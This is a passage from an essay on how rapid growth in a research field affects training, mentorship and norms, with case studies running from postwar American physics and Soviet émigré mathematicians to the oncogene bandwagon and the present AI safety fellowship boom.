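Doubling every 1.7 years means growth of 50% a year. With a five-year doctorate, a field could keep that up only if, say, half its physicists supervised five students each. Output can rise that fast for a while if it starts far below the field's training capacity, as it did in 1945, when the war had emptied the graduate schools and veterans were about to fill them. Growth later slowed, and Bettencourt and colleagues put the average doubling time of graduate enrolment up to the late 1960s at 6.2 years. The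 number of universities awarding physics PhDs also grew, from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

Fear of the Soviet Union kept the funding coming. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, compiled figures that seemed to show the Soviet Union producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. DeWitt warned at length that the ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health taken together, and that many of the Soviet students were taking correspondence courses. In physics the United States was ahead by two to one. But officials, journalists and prominent physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings, and the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 made the apparent gap seem urgent.

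Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. At the time, American universities awarded only 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

When the boom ended, annual physics PhDs fell by 47% between 1971 and 1980. In 1963, employers offered 514 jobs through the American Institute of Physics, and 449 people registered to look for one. In 1971, there were 53 jobs for 1,053 people. A doctorate takes years, so many of them had chosen physics when the prospects still looked excellent.

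### What the large classes left out

The equations of quantum mechanics don't settle what happens during a measurement, or whether an electron has a definite position beforehand. In the 1930s American physicists taught questions like these as part of the subject. J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed them at length with about two dozen students at Berkeley, and examiners at Caltech asked candidates what the theory's central quantity, the wave function, meant physically. By the mid-1950s a typical first-year graduate course had 40 to 60 students, and the largest had over 100. One Caltech student complained in 1953 that his work on paradoxes "was of no use in the exam", which consisted of standard calculations.

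Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, argues that the numbers caused the change in teaching. He examined lecture notes from graduate courses given between 1950 and 1961 and measured how much of each course dealt with interpretation. His lecture slides give the averages:

| Type of course | Students enrolled | Share of material on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Philosophical" | 12.7 | 12.8% |
| "Pragmatic" | 39.3 | 2.6% |

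Grouping the courses by style produced part of the gap in the last column. The finding is that the pragmatic courses had three times as many students, but the notes Kaiser cites for these years come from only nine courses. He had to estimate most of the enrolments from the number of PhDs each department awarded four and five years later, although the estimates matched the records wherever records survived.

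For his other evidence, Kaiser and his assistants sorted all 6,261 homework problems in the 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics that American physicists published between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% required students to explain anything in words.

Interpretation was dropped because it is harder to teach and test in large classes than calculation. In a 1956 review, the physicist Edward Gerjuoy remarked that when a lecturer talks about interpretation, the baffled student hardly knows what to write down, and the lecturer usually avoids asking about it afterwards. A calculation has a right answer, so an assistant can mark a hundred students' answers to the same problem. Stanford's physicists used to write notes on how each student had done in the oral examination, such as "thinks on his feet". They stopped doing this as the yearly intake rose from about a dozen to 30, and they considered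 using true-or-false examinations.

Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, considers several other explanations. Physicists had probably not solved the puzzles, since researchers outside the United States were still working on them. Weapons work did not turn every American physicist into a pragmatist either. Lothar Nordheim, who helped run the wartime laboratory at Oak Ridge and later worked on the hydrogen bomb, spent much of his 1950 course at Duke on the conceptual problems, with a class of a dozen students. Kaiser also found no correlation between the style of a department's courses and where its students got jobs, which is evidence against the idea that departments were responding to employers who wanted people who could calculate.

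Comparisons across countries and over time support his explanation better than the nine courses do. Britain and the Soviet Union also had a surge of physics students, and their textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrolments fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no such surge, and their textbooks kept long chapters on interpretation. In the United States, discussion questions came back after the crash. Stanford's intake dropped from 37 in 1969 to 16 in 1972, when 40% of the problems in its main examination called for short answers or essays, nearly double the earlier share.

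Class size probably explains a good deal of the shift, though it is hard to say how much. Other things also changed around 1970, including students' taste for philosophy, and politics had affected the textbooks. The main American alternative to the calculating style was a 1951 textbook by David Bohm. Princeton forced Bohm out soon after the book appeared because he had refused to name names to a congressional committee, and no new edition came out in his lifetime.

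Kaiser denies that any of this was "dumbing down". The later editions of the most popular textbook set first-year students problems that leading physicists could not have solved a decade or two earlier. But students lost practice with questions that had no standard method, and some of those questions turned out to matter. According to MIT News' *How growth of the scientific enterprise influenced a century of quantum physics*, physicists on the margins of the profession made key advances after the crash on entanglement, the linked behaviour of distant particles. John Clauser, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for such work, had met colleagues who didn't think it was part of science.

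The need to train students also affected which faculty could stay. In the early 1950s, Berkeley dismissed a young theorist even though his department chair considered his research and teaching more than adequate. The problems he worked on were too hard to divide into thesis topics, and the department had more than 200 graduate students who needed topics.

### What happens to the students of busy mentors

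*The Role of Mentorship in Protégé Performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) bears on how many students a mentor can attend to. It used a database of mathematicians and their doctoral supervisors, and measured success by how many students a person went on to train. Students of supervisors who trained many people went on to train 29% more students than expected if they were taught in the first third of the supervisor's career, and 31% fewer if they were taught in the last third. Students of supervisors who trained few people went on to train 37% more than expected.

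This is consistent with supervisors with more students having less time for each. But ambitious students may also prefer rising supervisors to eminent ones near retirement, and someone can train many students without training them well.

*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) came closer to measuring tacit skill. It used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare students whose mentors had not yet won a prize but later did with students whose mentors had similar records at the time. The students of future winners were two to four times as likely to win prizes, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. They did best if they worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with the mentor, which suggests they had learned something more general than a topic. However, students who can spot a future prizewinner may already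 have good judgment, and prizewinners can nominate their former students for honors.

The effect of group size is the most relevant to a fast-growing field. In *Academic Mentees Thrive in Big Groups, but Survive in Small Groups* (2025), Xing and colleagues found that students from large groups were more likely to leave academia than students from small ones. Those who stayed did better on average than their counterparts from small groups. That could be because large groups teach well, or because only their strongest students remain. Either way, raising s may add fewer long-term researchers than the formula predicts.

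### Fellowships and courses in AI safety

Most AI safety fellowships last about three months. cleverhack lists 12 weeks for MATS, 13 for LASR Labs in London and 10 for ERA in Cambridge, while Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, lasts five months. Some MATS fellows can stay for another six to twelve months. MATS also offers a salaried residency of up to two years, but it takes at most 30 people a year and is meant for researchers who already have their own agenda.

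If the spring 2026 estimate is right and 2,000 to 2,500 people complete a three-month fellowship that year, an average of 500 to 625 are in training at any one time. At three fellows per mentor, they need about 170 to 210 mentors year-round. That is 15–19% of the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount, close to the example's m = 0.2. However, many programmes run in seasons, so they could need twice as many mentors at the busiest times.

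Mentors look scarcer if only people with some years in the field count as trained. Even if all of the 400 to 680 people from 2022 had stayed, between a quarter and a half of them would now have to be mentoring at any given time. The programmes probably also use mentors who are fairly new to the field, and academics outside the headcount. An academic with twenty years in machine learning may be excellent at teaching research in general but know little about what AI safety researchers have already tried.

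Courses need fewer experienced people. BlueDot runs introductory courses, including one on strategy for advanced AI and another on governance. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work in four to five weeks. Its whole curriculum is online, so people who don't get a place can work through it alone. A course like this can teach people to examine a model's internal workings and check that their code does what they think it does. As with the quantum mechanics textbooks, exercises with a checkable answer are the easiest to give to thousands of people.

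The ability to choose good problems, which AI safety researchers call "research taste", is hard to put into a curriculum, but some have tried to write it down. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, published *Research Taste Exercises* in 2021. One exercise is to list some research ideas, ask an experienced mentor to rate them, and discuss the ratings that seem wrong. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has mentored many MATS fellows, wrote in 2025 that taste develops slowly because each project provides so little feedback, and that a good mentor can speed this up. The advice seems sensible, but much of it requires a mentor, and people without mentors are the most likely to rely on written advice.

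The best evidence of results is what alumni do afterwards. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni are still in the field, which shows at least that the programme finds people who want to stay and whom employers want. The figure doesn't show how much they learned from the programme, and because admission is so selective, many might have found these jobs anyway. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would better show the programme's effect.

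Whether fellows find jobs is also a doubtful measure of their judgment. American physicists found work easily in the 1950s and could hardly find any in 1971, and the quality of their training explains little of the difference. In a field growing by 40% a year, employers may hire nearly anyone competent. They may also share the mentors' opinions about which research is promising, and so hire fellows who have absorbed those opinions, whether or not the opinions are right. A more direct test would be to ask former fellows, rejected applicants and experienced researchers to predict which of a set of proposed projects will produce useful results, and then check their predictions a few years later.

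## When newcomers adopt a field's norms and when they change them

A fellow who spends three months with a mentor picks up skills, but also opinions about which arguments deserve an answer, what is too dangerous to publish and which employers are respectable. Learning a field's norms and beliefs is called socialization. Newcomers can also change those norms and beliefs, and when most people in a field are new, it isn't obvious which effect will be stronger. Two models from 1991 set out the possibilities, although both describe organizations rather than research fields.

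### What a group learns from its recruits

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, imagined an organization with a "code", the set of beliefs that the organization teaches as true. Reality consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1, that nobody can check directly. Each of the 50 members holds a belief about every fact, recorded as +1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The members start with random beliefs, and the code starts at 0 on every fact.

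In every period, members learn from the code. Wherever the code holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member switches to it with probability p₁, the socialization rate. The code also learns, but only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes to their view with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)^k

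Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With p₂ = 0.5, the code changes 50% of the time if k is 1 and 87.5% of the time if k is 3.

Eventually the members and the code agree on everything, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. March simulated each combination of learning rates 80 times and found that the code ended up most accurate when it learned quickly from members who learned slowly. A member gains by copying the code, which is usually closer to the truth than the average member. But the code can only learn from members whose beliefs differ from it, and fast learners adopt its beliefs before it can incorporate what they knew. A mixture of very fast and very slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but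 the fast ones got most of the benefit, so members have no obvious personal reason to learn slowly.

March then let each member leave with a fixed probability each period, and replaced those who left with recruits who had random beliefs. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. If socialization was fast, moderate turnover still made the code more accurate, because a few recruits happened to be right where the code was wrong. If socialization was slow, turnover made it less accurate, because members already disagreed enough and now left before they had learned much. Turnover helped most when reality changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each period, the code of a group with no turnover ended up no better than chance, while replacing 10% of members per period kept it moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the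 simulation, also found that a little turnover helps and makes up for fast socialization.

March's model is not enough to conclude that an influx is good for AI safety. March kept the group at 50, so each recruit replaced somebody, whereas a growing field adds recruits and keeps most of its incumbents. March also pointed out that recruits who already resemble the code bring much less benefit, and a fellowship that rejects most applicants can easily fill with people who agree with the mentors. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the better-informed members can be identified. In a field that may not find out for years which of its ideas were right, confident or senior people may have the influence that March gave to the better informed.

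### Hiring, socialization and departures

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll studied how strongly members hold a culture, whether or not its beliefs are true. Their 1991 paper "Keeping the Faith" scored each member of a simulated organization on how fully they had absorbed its culture. The model has three components, which their later book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* describes as hiring, socialization and turnover.

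A simpler version that tracks only the average score shows how these interact. Let C be the average, from 0 for no attachment to the culture to 1 for complete attachment. Recruits arrive with a score of c₀, and the organization hires at a yearly rate h, as a share of its members. Socialization pulls everyone towards 1 at a rate s. If people leave regardless of their scores,

dC/dt = s(1 − C) − h(C − c₀)

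and the average settles at

C* = (s + h·c₀) / (s + h)

Suppose recruits arrive with a score of 0.2 and socialization closes half of the remaining gap each year, so that s = 0.69. An organization of constant size that replaces 10% of its members a year settles at a score of 0.90. One that loses 10% a year but grows by 40% a year, as AI safety may have done, has an h of about 0.44 and settles at a score of 0.69. Growth therefore dilutes the culture, but the score stabilizes at a lower level instead of continuing to fall.

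The faster-growing organization also returns to its usual level sooner after a disturbance, because the gap shrinks at the rate s + h and the people who lived through the disturbance soon become a small minority. In this example, half of the gap disappears in about seven months instead of ten or eleven. "Keeping the Faith" also found, surprisingly, that rapid growth and high turnover made cultures more stable. It found that cultures grew stronger while organizations shrank, and in the formula, the average likewise rises towards 1 when an organization stops hiring and h is zero.

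Growth looks less benign in *Come Together*, which applied an established model of this kind to mergers. Growth slowed the integration of the two cultures, shrinkage promoted it, and a merged firm recovered its culture fastest when its size stayed constant. A culture can therefore settle quickly at a new level without returning to the old one.

All this depends on socialization pulling people towards a fixed ideal. In a company, management can supply that ideal. If newcomers learn only from the people around them, they move towards the current average instead. That pulls the most committed members down as much as it pulls the others up, so the average drifts towards c₀ as new people arrive. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* describes a model in which every member influences every other, and the influence between two people depends on how similar they are.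 In such a network, a large cohort of similar newcomers might mostly influence one another.

A research field has no management, so to keep its norms through an influx it needs something the influx doesn't dilute, such as a canon, a founder who teaches the main course (as Delbrück did for the phage group), or a funder with firm views. It also needs s to stay high, which is difficult when mentors are scarce.

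### How large a minority has to be

Neither model includes people who set out to change a norm. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group looked at a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

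In five of the groups, the confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the remaining five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and they won over at least 72% of the other participants in each group. In one matched pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

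The threshold arises because people choose names based on recent experience. The researchers' model fitted best when players remembered about 12 encounters. If a quarter of the population uses the new name, a player has roughly a 1.4% chance of having met it in most of the last 12. If 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Each player who switches makes the new name more common. Above the threshold, this leads more players to switch, but below it, those who switched keep meeting the old name and switch back.

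Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. It rises when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. Earlier simulations had suggested 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested about 30%.

Even on the lowest estimate, the share of newcomers in AI safety is far above the threshold. But the confederates all wanted the same thing and never gave in, whereas newcomers arrive with many different habits, and most want incumbents to accept and hire them. If newcomers make up 60% of a field but divide evenly among four ways of doing things, each way has the support of only 15% of the field. Experienced machine-learning researchers are more like the confederates because they bring the same habits without planning to, including publishing at conferences, releasing code and comparing methods on benchmarks.

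An influx may also change what people want before anyone openly breaks a norm. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory test of this, in which preferences shifted gradually and many groups kept a norm after it had become harmful to them. A field could similarly keep a rule that most of its members privately dislike.

The threshold should also depend on the norm. A name for a face is useful only if other people use it too, so people have a reason to keep the old one. A norm of keeping dangerous ideas secret is easier to break, because one person who publishes such an idea undoes the restraint of everyone else who had thought of it. This norm can fail long before a quarter of the field rejects it.

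### Evidence from online communities

In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 112 Reddit forums with about 84,000 users. They treated each user's comments as a mixture of the forum's own language and the language of other forums where that person had recently posted. A model that combined the two predicted new users' words slightly better than one that assumed complete conformity, and both did far better than a model that assumed none. So newcomers did bring some of their old habits, but the forum influenced them more than they influenced it.

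Sudden growth hasn't usually overturned this pattern. In their review of earlier work, Koshy and colleagues describe forums whose language didn't change significantly after Reddit started showing them to everyone by default, which brought a surge of users. Another study found a small association between growth and a loss of distinctive language, but no consistent evidence on whether newcomers or long-standing users caused it. On Reddit, a few volunteer moderators can make rules and remove comments, so they may provide the fixed ideal that keeps a culture stable in Harrison and Carroll's model.

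Established members don't always keep up when a norm changes. In "No Country for Old Members" (2013), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues followed the language of two beer-reviewing communities over several years. Members first adopted the community's language and later stopped adapting, according to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of such research. They typically stopped about a third of the way through their time there, whether they stayed one year or ten, according to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, on Kilgarriff's blog. The community's norms kept changing after that.

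If researchers behaved like users of the beer sites, one who stayed for thirty years would stop adapting after ten. But those users may have quit because the language had changed, or stopped adapting because they were already losing interest. Researchers also have salaries and reputations that keep them in a field whose habits they dislike, so a specialty may retain more people who follow old norms than a beer forum does.

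Newcomers led a change in spelling in an Instagram community that promoted eating disorders, where members deliberately altered words such as "anorexia". *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) found that individual members drifted back towards standard spelling the longer they stayed, but each new wave of committed newcomers took the alterations further, so the community as a whole moved away from standard spelling. A research field could likewise become more radical even as each of its members grew more moderate.

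Wikipedia is closer to a research field than the spelling and beer vocabulary examples, because its editors judge each other's work and reject what falls short, while little depends on which word someone uses. The number of active editors began to fall in 2007, shortly after a period of exponential growth. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, traced much of the decline to the defences the community had built to cope with that growth.

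The researchers sorted a sample of newcomers by hand to identify the good ones, meaning those who had tried to contribute something useful. Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) notes that the share of good newcomers had stayed the same since 2006, but other editors were undoing more of their work. Many used software that let them reject an edit in seconds. Fewer good newcomers stayed, and it became harder for newcomers in particular to change the written rules. Halfaker told the University of Minnesota, in *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, that a new editor had to get past an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection".

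The study doesn't prove that rejection caused the whole decline. By 2007 volunteers had written many of the easiest articles, which may have left less for beginners to do. But a fall in the quality of newcomers can't explain why editors rejected more good ones. Established members who remember many bad contributions may keep expecting them from every newcomer.

### The culture that newcomers to AI safety met

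In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that several overlapping communities had merged into one, drawing on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly). They also argued that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, the forum where a student first reads about AI's dangers also hosts career advice, prize announcements and discussion of the resulting papers.

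This describes well how the dedicated organizations have passed on their culture, but it doesn't show what proportion of newcomers go through that process. That proportion is probably falling. A growing share of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences has no detectable link to the field's organizations and funders, and most of the researchers who wrote them probably learned their norms in ordinary machine-learning laboratories.

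The change is easiest to trace in attitudes to publishing. In 2011 Bostrom published a classification of "information hazards", harms that can come from spreading true information. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most new results private by default. It was concerned that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without worrying whether each idea was safe to share. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, but released it that November.

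By April 2023, some researchers were worried that interpretability could also help companies build more capable models. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the field's early discussion, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to improve capabilities and sharing the rest only within a small trusted circle. Interpretability is now the largest safety topic at the main conferences, so publication is clearly the normal practice, though some researchers may still hold back their riskiest results, which wouldn't appear in a count of papers.

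Newcomers from machine learning may have brought the habit of publishing with them. Beginners also have a strong reason to publish, because a mentor who has never met them can judge only what they've written. People who already have a job and a reputation among friends can more easily keep their work secret. But the norm of secrecy also lost its main defender for reasons unrelated to newcomers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in December 2020 that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it later turned towards public communication and policy. Many established researchers, including Olah, had published throughout, so secrecy was probably never the norm of the whole field. Its decline is therefore weaker evidence of newcomers' influence than it first appears.

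### Whether to work for an AI company

Attitudes to the AI companies haven't moved steadily in one direction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, had authors at Google and OpenAI, and a safety job at such a company became an ordinary ambition for many researchers. Katja Grace, an incumbent who studies the future of AI, wrote in December 2022 that people worried about AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. One reason Grace discussed for this was a reluctance to treat AI researchers as opponents.

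Criticism of the AI companies sharpened in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May and said the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, so his objection was to OpenAI rather than to working at any AI company. In July Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, argued that the careers organization 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, but 80,000 Hours kept listing some. The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

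Newcomers don't seem to have driven these changes. Grace and Arnold had been part of the old network for years. So had Hubinger, a former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Incumbents were on both sides, and they were responding to what the companies did. An influx can still affect which side gains support, because newcomers need jobs and the companies offer some of the best paid. But a norm can change during an influx without changing because of it. Surveying newcomers and incumbents every year with the same questions could show which happened.

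### LessWrong's new users

LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, tightened its moderation in response to an influx of new users. Arnold announced in April 2023 that many recent arrivals seemed interested in discussing AI but not committed to the site's standards of argument. The moderators raised the bar for new users' first posts and wrote a guide to what they expected. They also began publishing a list of rejected posts with reasons, and limiting how often people could post if others had voted down their recent contributions. In March 2025 they added rules on text written with language models, including a guideline to spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

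The moderators argue that the site is useful only if experienced people still want to read it. A researcher who has to answer the same beginner's objection every week will eventually stop, and the next beginner will then get no answer. Carrillo and Gromb, in *Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations*, give a more general reason to protect a shared culture. People are more willing to learn skills that are useful only within a culture if they expect it to last. One such skill is stating exactly what evidence would change your mind, which takes effort to learn and is useful mainly among people who do the same.

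Carrillo and Gromb also show that old and uniform organizations are reluctant to change when their circumstances do. Critics of insider control can point to LessWrong, which gives more weight to votes from users who have already earned many votes. This keeps standards steady during an influx, but it lets incumbents decide what counts as a good argument. A moderator may mistake a sound objection for ignorance because its vocabulary is unfamiliar. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other, which raises the same concern on a larger scale.

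Both sides can be right, since a filter that removes a lot of poor work may also remove good work by strangers. The list of rejected posts could be used to measure how much good work is lost. Experts from outside the community could rate a sample of rejected posts mixed with accepted posts by new users, with all names removed, much as Halfaker and colleagues sorted Wikipedia's newcomers. If a large share of the rejected posts were good, that would suggest LessWrong has Wikipedia's problem. The test would still miss people who read the rules and decided not to post.

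## How an influx moves researchers between problems

Newcomers affect which problems a field's members study. When many people take up a problem, they publish ideas and build tools that others can use, which makes the problem more attractive. But they also compete for results, journal pages and jobs, which makes it less attractive. Economists have tried to measure which effect is stronger in two cases where politics, rather than the state of the science, determined when the newcomers arrived.

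### Spillovers and competition

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, divide a science into a field S, which receives most of the newcomers, and a field A, which receives few. After the influx, the productivity of a researcher in S changes relative to that of a researcher in A by

(θ − 1/σ)(m_S − m_A)

Here m_S and m_A are the percentage increases in the number of researchers in each field. The local spillover, θ, is the percentage by which a researcher's productivity rises when the field's stock of ideas grows by 1%. The model assumes that this stock grows in proportion to the number of researchers. The competitive effect, 1/σ, is the percentage by which productivity falls when the number of researchers in the field grows by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is high if work in one field can easily replace work in the other, in which case a surplus of researchers in S does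 little to lower the relative value of what they produce.

Since S receives more newcomers than A, researchers in S gain only if θ is greater than 1/σ. Suppose that θ is 0.10 and 1/σ is 0.25, and that the influx enlarges S by 10% and A by 2%. Productivity in S then falls by 1.2% relative to A. The formula omits ideas that help the whole science equally, because they don't change the productivity of S relative to A.

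Researchers' moves between fields give indirect evidence about θ and σ, which cannot be observed directly. Changing fields is hard, so someone who was content in S should leave only if the influx has made S worse by enough to justify the move. If many people leave, competition must have outweighed spillovers by a wide margin. This inference fails if something else drove them out, so Borjas and Doran needed a natural experiment, an outside event that affects one group but not a comparable one.

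### American mathematicians after 1992

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 mathematicians, about a tenth of the country's total, emigrated. Around a third of them settled in the United States. American mathematicians hadn't expected this when they chose their specialties, and some specialties were much more exposed to the influx than others. Partial and ordinary differential equations, for example, made up almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but about 5% of American ones.

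Borjas and Doran obtained records of 711,497 papers that 78,684 American mathematicians published between 1940 and 2009. They called the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". Among the Americans who had started publishing before 1992, they compared those whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field with the rest.

In the 1980s, researchers who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30–35% of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005, they wrote about 50% outside them. Researchers who had started elsewhere kept writing about 20% of their papers in Soviet-style fields, so hardly any of them moved toward the new ideas. Adjusted for experience and for differences between individuals and years, departures from Soviet-style fields rose by about 12 percentage points relative to moves into them.

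The corresponding increase among mathematicians outside both the United States and the Soviet Union was 9.4 points, only 3.1 points less than the American one. Other countries also received Soviet mathematicians, but fewer in proportion. Weighted by how much the émigrés had published, the influx enlarged American mathematics by 3.4% and mathematics elsewhere by 2.0%. Extrapolating from this difference, Borjas and Doran estimate that the influx caused 7.5 points of the American rise. The remaining 5 or so would then be a worldwide drift away from these subjects. But this estimate is valid only if the effect was proportional to the size of the influx and nothing else set the United States apart.

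The evidence on new entrants is stronger. Among American mathematicians, 32.0% of those who began publishing before 1992 wrote their first paper in a Soviet-style field, compared with 25.1% of those who began later. The American share fell 5.5 points more than the share among beginners in other countries, so most of the drop seems particular to the United States. Beginners can easily avoid a crowded specialty because they have no old one to give up. They also had reason to worry about jobs, since citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty posts in mathematics in the 1991–92 hiring season.

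The most productive incumbents mostly stayed in their fields. Among mathematicians who had started in Soviet-style fields, the influx did not affect whether the top 1% or so, who had published at least 3.5 papers a year, tried an American-style field for the first time. Prolific mathematicians could change fields faster than others, so they were probably able to leave. Borjas and Doran infer that they gained enough from their new colleagues' ideas to make up for the competition. However, the difference between prolific and ordinary mathematicians was too small to be statistically reliable when measured by where they published overall instead of by first attempts in a new field.

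Those who left often went a long time without publishing. Before 1992, people who had started in Soviet-style fields published their first American-style paper an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper. Afterwards, the gap was 5.1 years. Borjas and Doran can't tell whether these researchers needed the time to learn a new subject or moved because they had already stopped getting results.

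### American chemists after 1933

An earlier wave of refugees had the opposite effect on new entrants. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933 and from Austrian ones in 1938. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, identified 26 dismissed chemists who later worked in the United States. They compared 60 patent classes in which these émigrés held American patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors increased by 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the others. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

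The émigrés might have chosen subjects that were about to boom. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would be active. They found an even larger increase of 71%. The estimate shrank when they controlled for how fast each class was already growing, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

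Nearly all of the increase came from people who were new to these subjects. The number of inventors who patented in a class for the first time rose by about 35% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others, and three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who had been active before 1933 did not become more productive and may have become slightly less so. The subjects may have spread through the émigrés' collaborators. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' subjects and often without the émigré. Some of that rise is automatic, because people had to have a patent to be counted in this group.

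In both studies, most incumbents didn't benefit. New entrants avoided the émigrés' subjects in mathematics but entered them in large numbers in chemistry.

Moser and colleagues suggest that the supply of journal space and other resources in mathematics was fixed in the short run. A mathematician who got a post or a place in a leading journal kept someone else out. The patent office has no such quota, and a chemical company that saw a profitable subject could hire more chemists to work on it. There were also more than ten times as many Soviet mathematicians as émigré chemistry professors, although younger chemists emigrated too. The chemists' subjects may also have been less crowded. Before 1933, their patent classes averaged 149 American patents a year, compared with 218 in the other classes.

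All of these explanations are plausible, and two cases are too few to distinguish between them. If fixed resources are the main reason, whether an influx attracts or repels people depends largely on whether jobs and money grow with it. In AI safety, funders have created hundreds of posts since 2022, but applicants for fellowships far outnumber the places.

### The oncogene bandwagon

A subject can also attract people because it is easy to enter. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied how a single approach spread through American cancer research within a few years. In a bandwagon, many researchers move quickly to one problem or method, partly because others are doing so. Fujimura interviewed scientists, students, research administrators and company managers, and observed laboratory work.

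The approach combined the theory that cancer arises when certain normal genes change into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes, with recombinant DNA techniques, which let biologists cut, copy and move genes. In the early 1970s, only a few specialists could use these techniques. By the early 1980s, a laboratory could order enzymes by post, follow a Cold Spring Harbor manual of recipes and buy a machine that made short pieces of DNA. One inventor of a DNA sequencing method gave it to a student with no sequencing experience, who sequenced a gene of about 1,000 units in seven months. Machines later did tasks that had once been enough for a thesis.

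Suppliers and manual writers had turned much of the tacit knowledge into products, whereas nobody managed to build Collins's laser from written instructions alone. The new users then learned from the theory which gene to examine and how to interpret the result. Fujimura calls the resulting problems "doable", meaning that a laboratory can solve them with the staff, money and equipment it has or can easily get.

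The oncogene researchers also made it easy for others to join. They sent out so many DNA samples for detecting oncogenes that one laboratory had a technician doing this full-time, until a national collection took over the job. They also wrote review articles listing questions for specialists in other areas to investigate.

Different groups had different reasons to accept. Tumour virologists, whose costly search for viruses that cause human cancer had drawn heavy criticism, could now study human genes. Molecular biologists gained access to cancer funding. The director of the National Cancer Institute found that members of Congress paid attention when he told them they carried genes that could cause cancer. New assistant professors needed results quickly because they had to show preliminary data to win a first grant. A graduate student in immunology switched to studying an oncogene after his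 professor pointed out that funding was available for it.

The National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, because the category was new in 1983. But funding for an older category, genetic manipulation in cancer research, also rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. According to Fujimura, by 1984 people were joining the field mainly because so many others had. The jobs, grants and training were now in oncogene research, so beginners had good reason to choose it whatever they thought of the theory.

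Other work lost support. The National Cancer Institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, although its director said the cut had scientific grounds. One senior researcher complained to Fujimura that beginners avoided difficult, fundamental problems and made small additions to a "well-plowed field".

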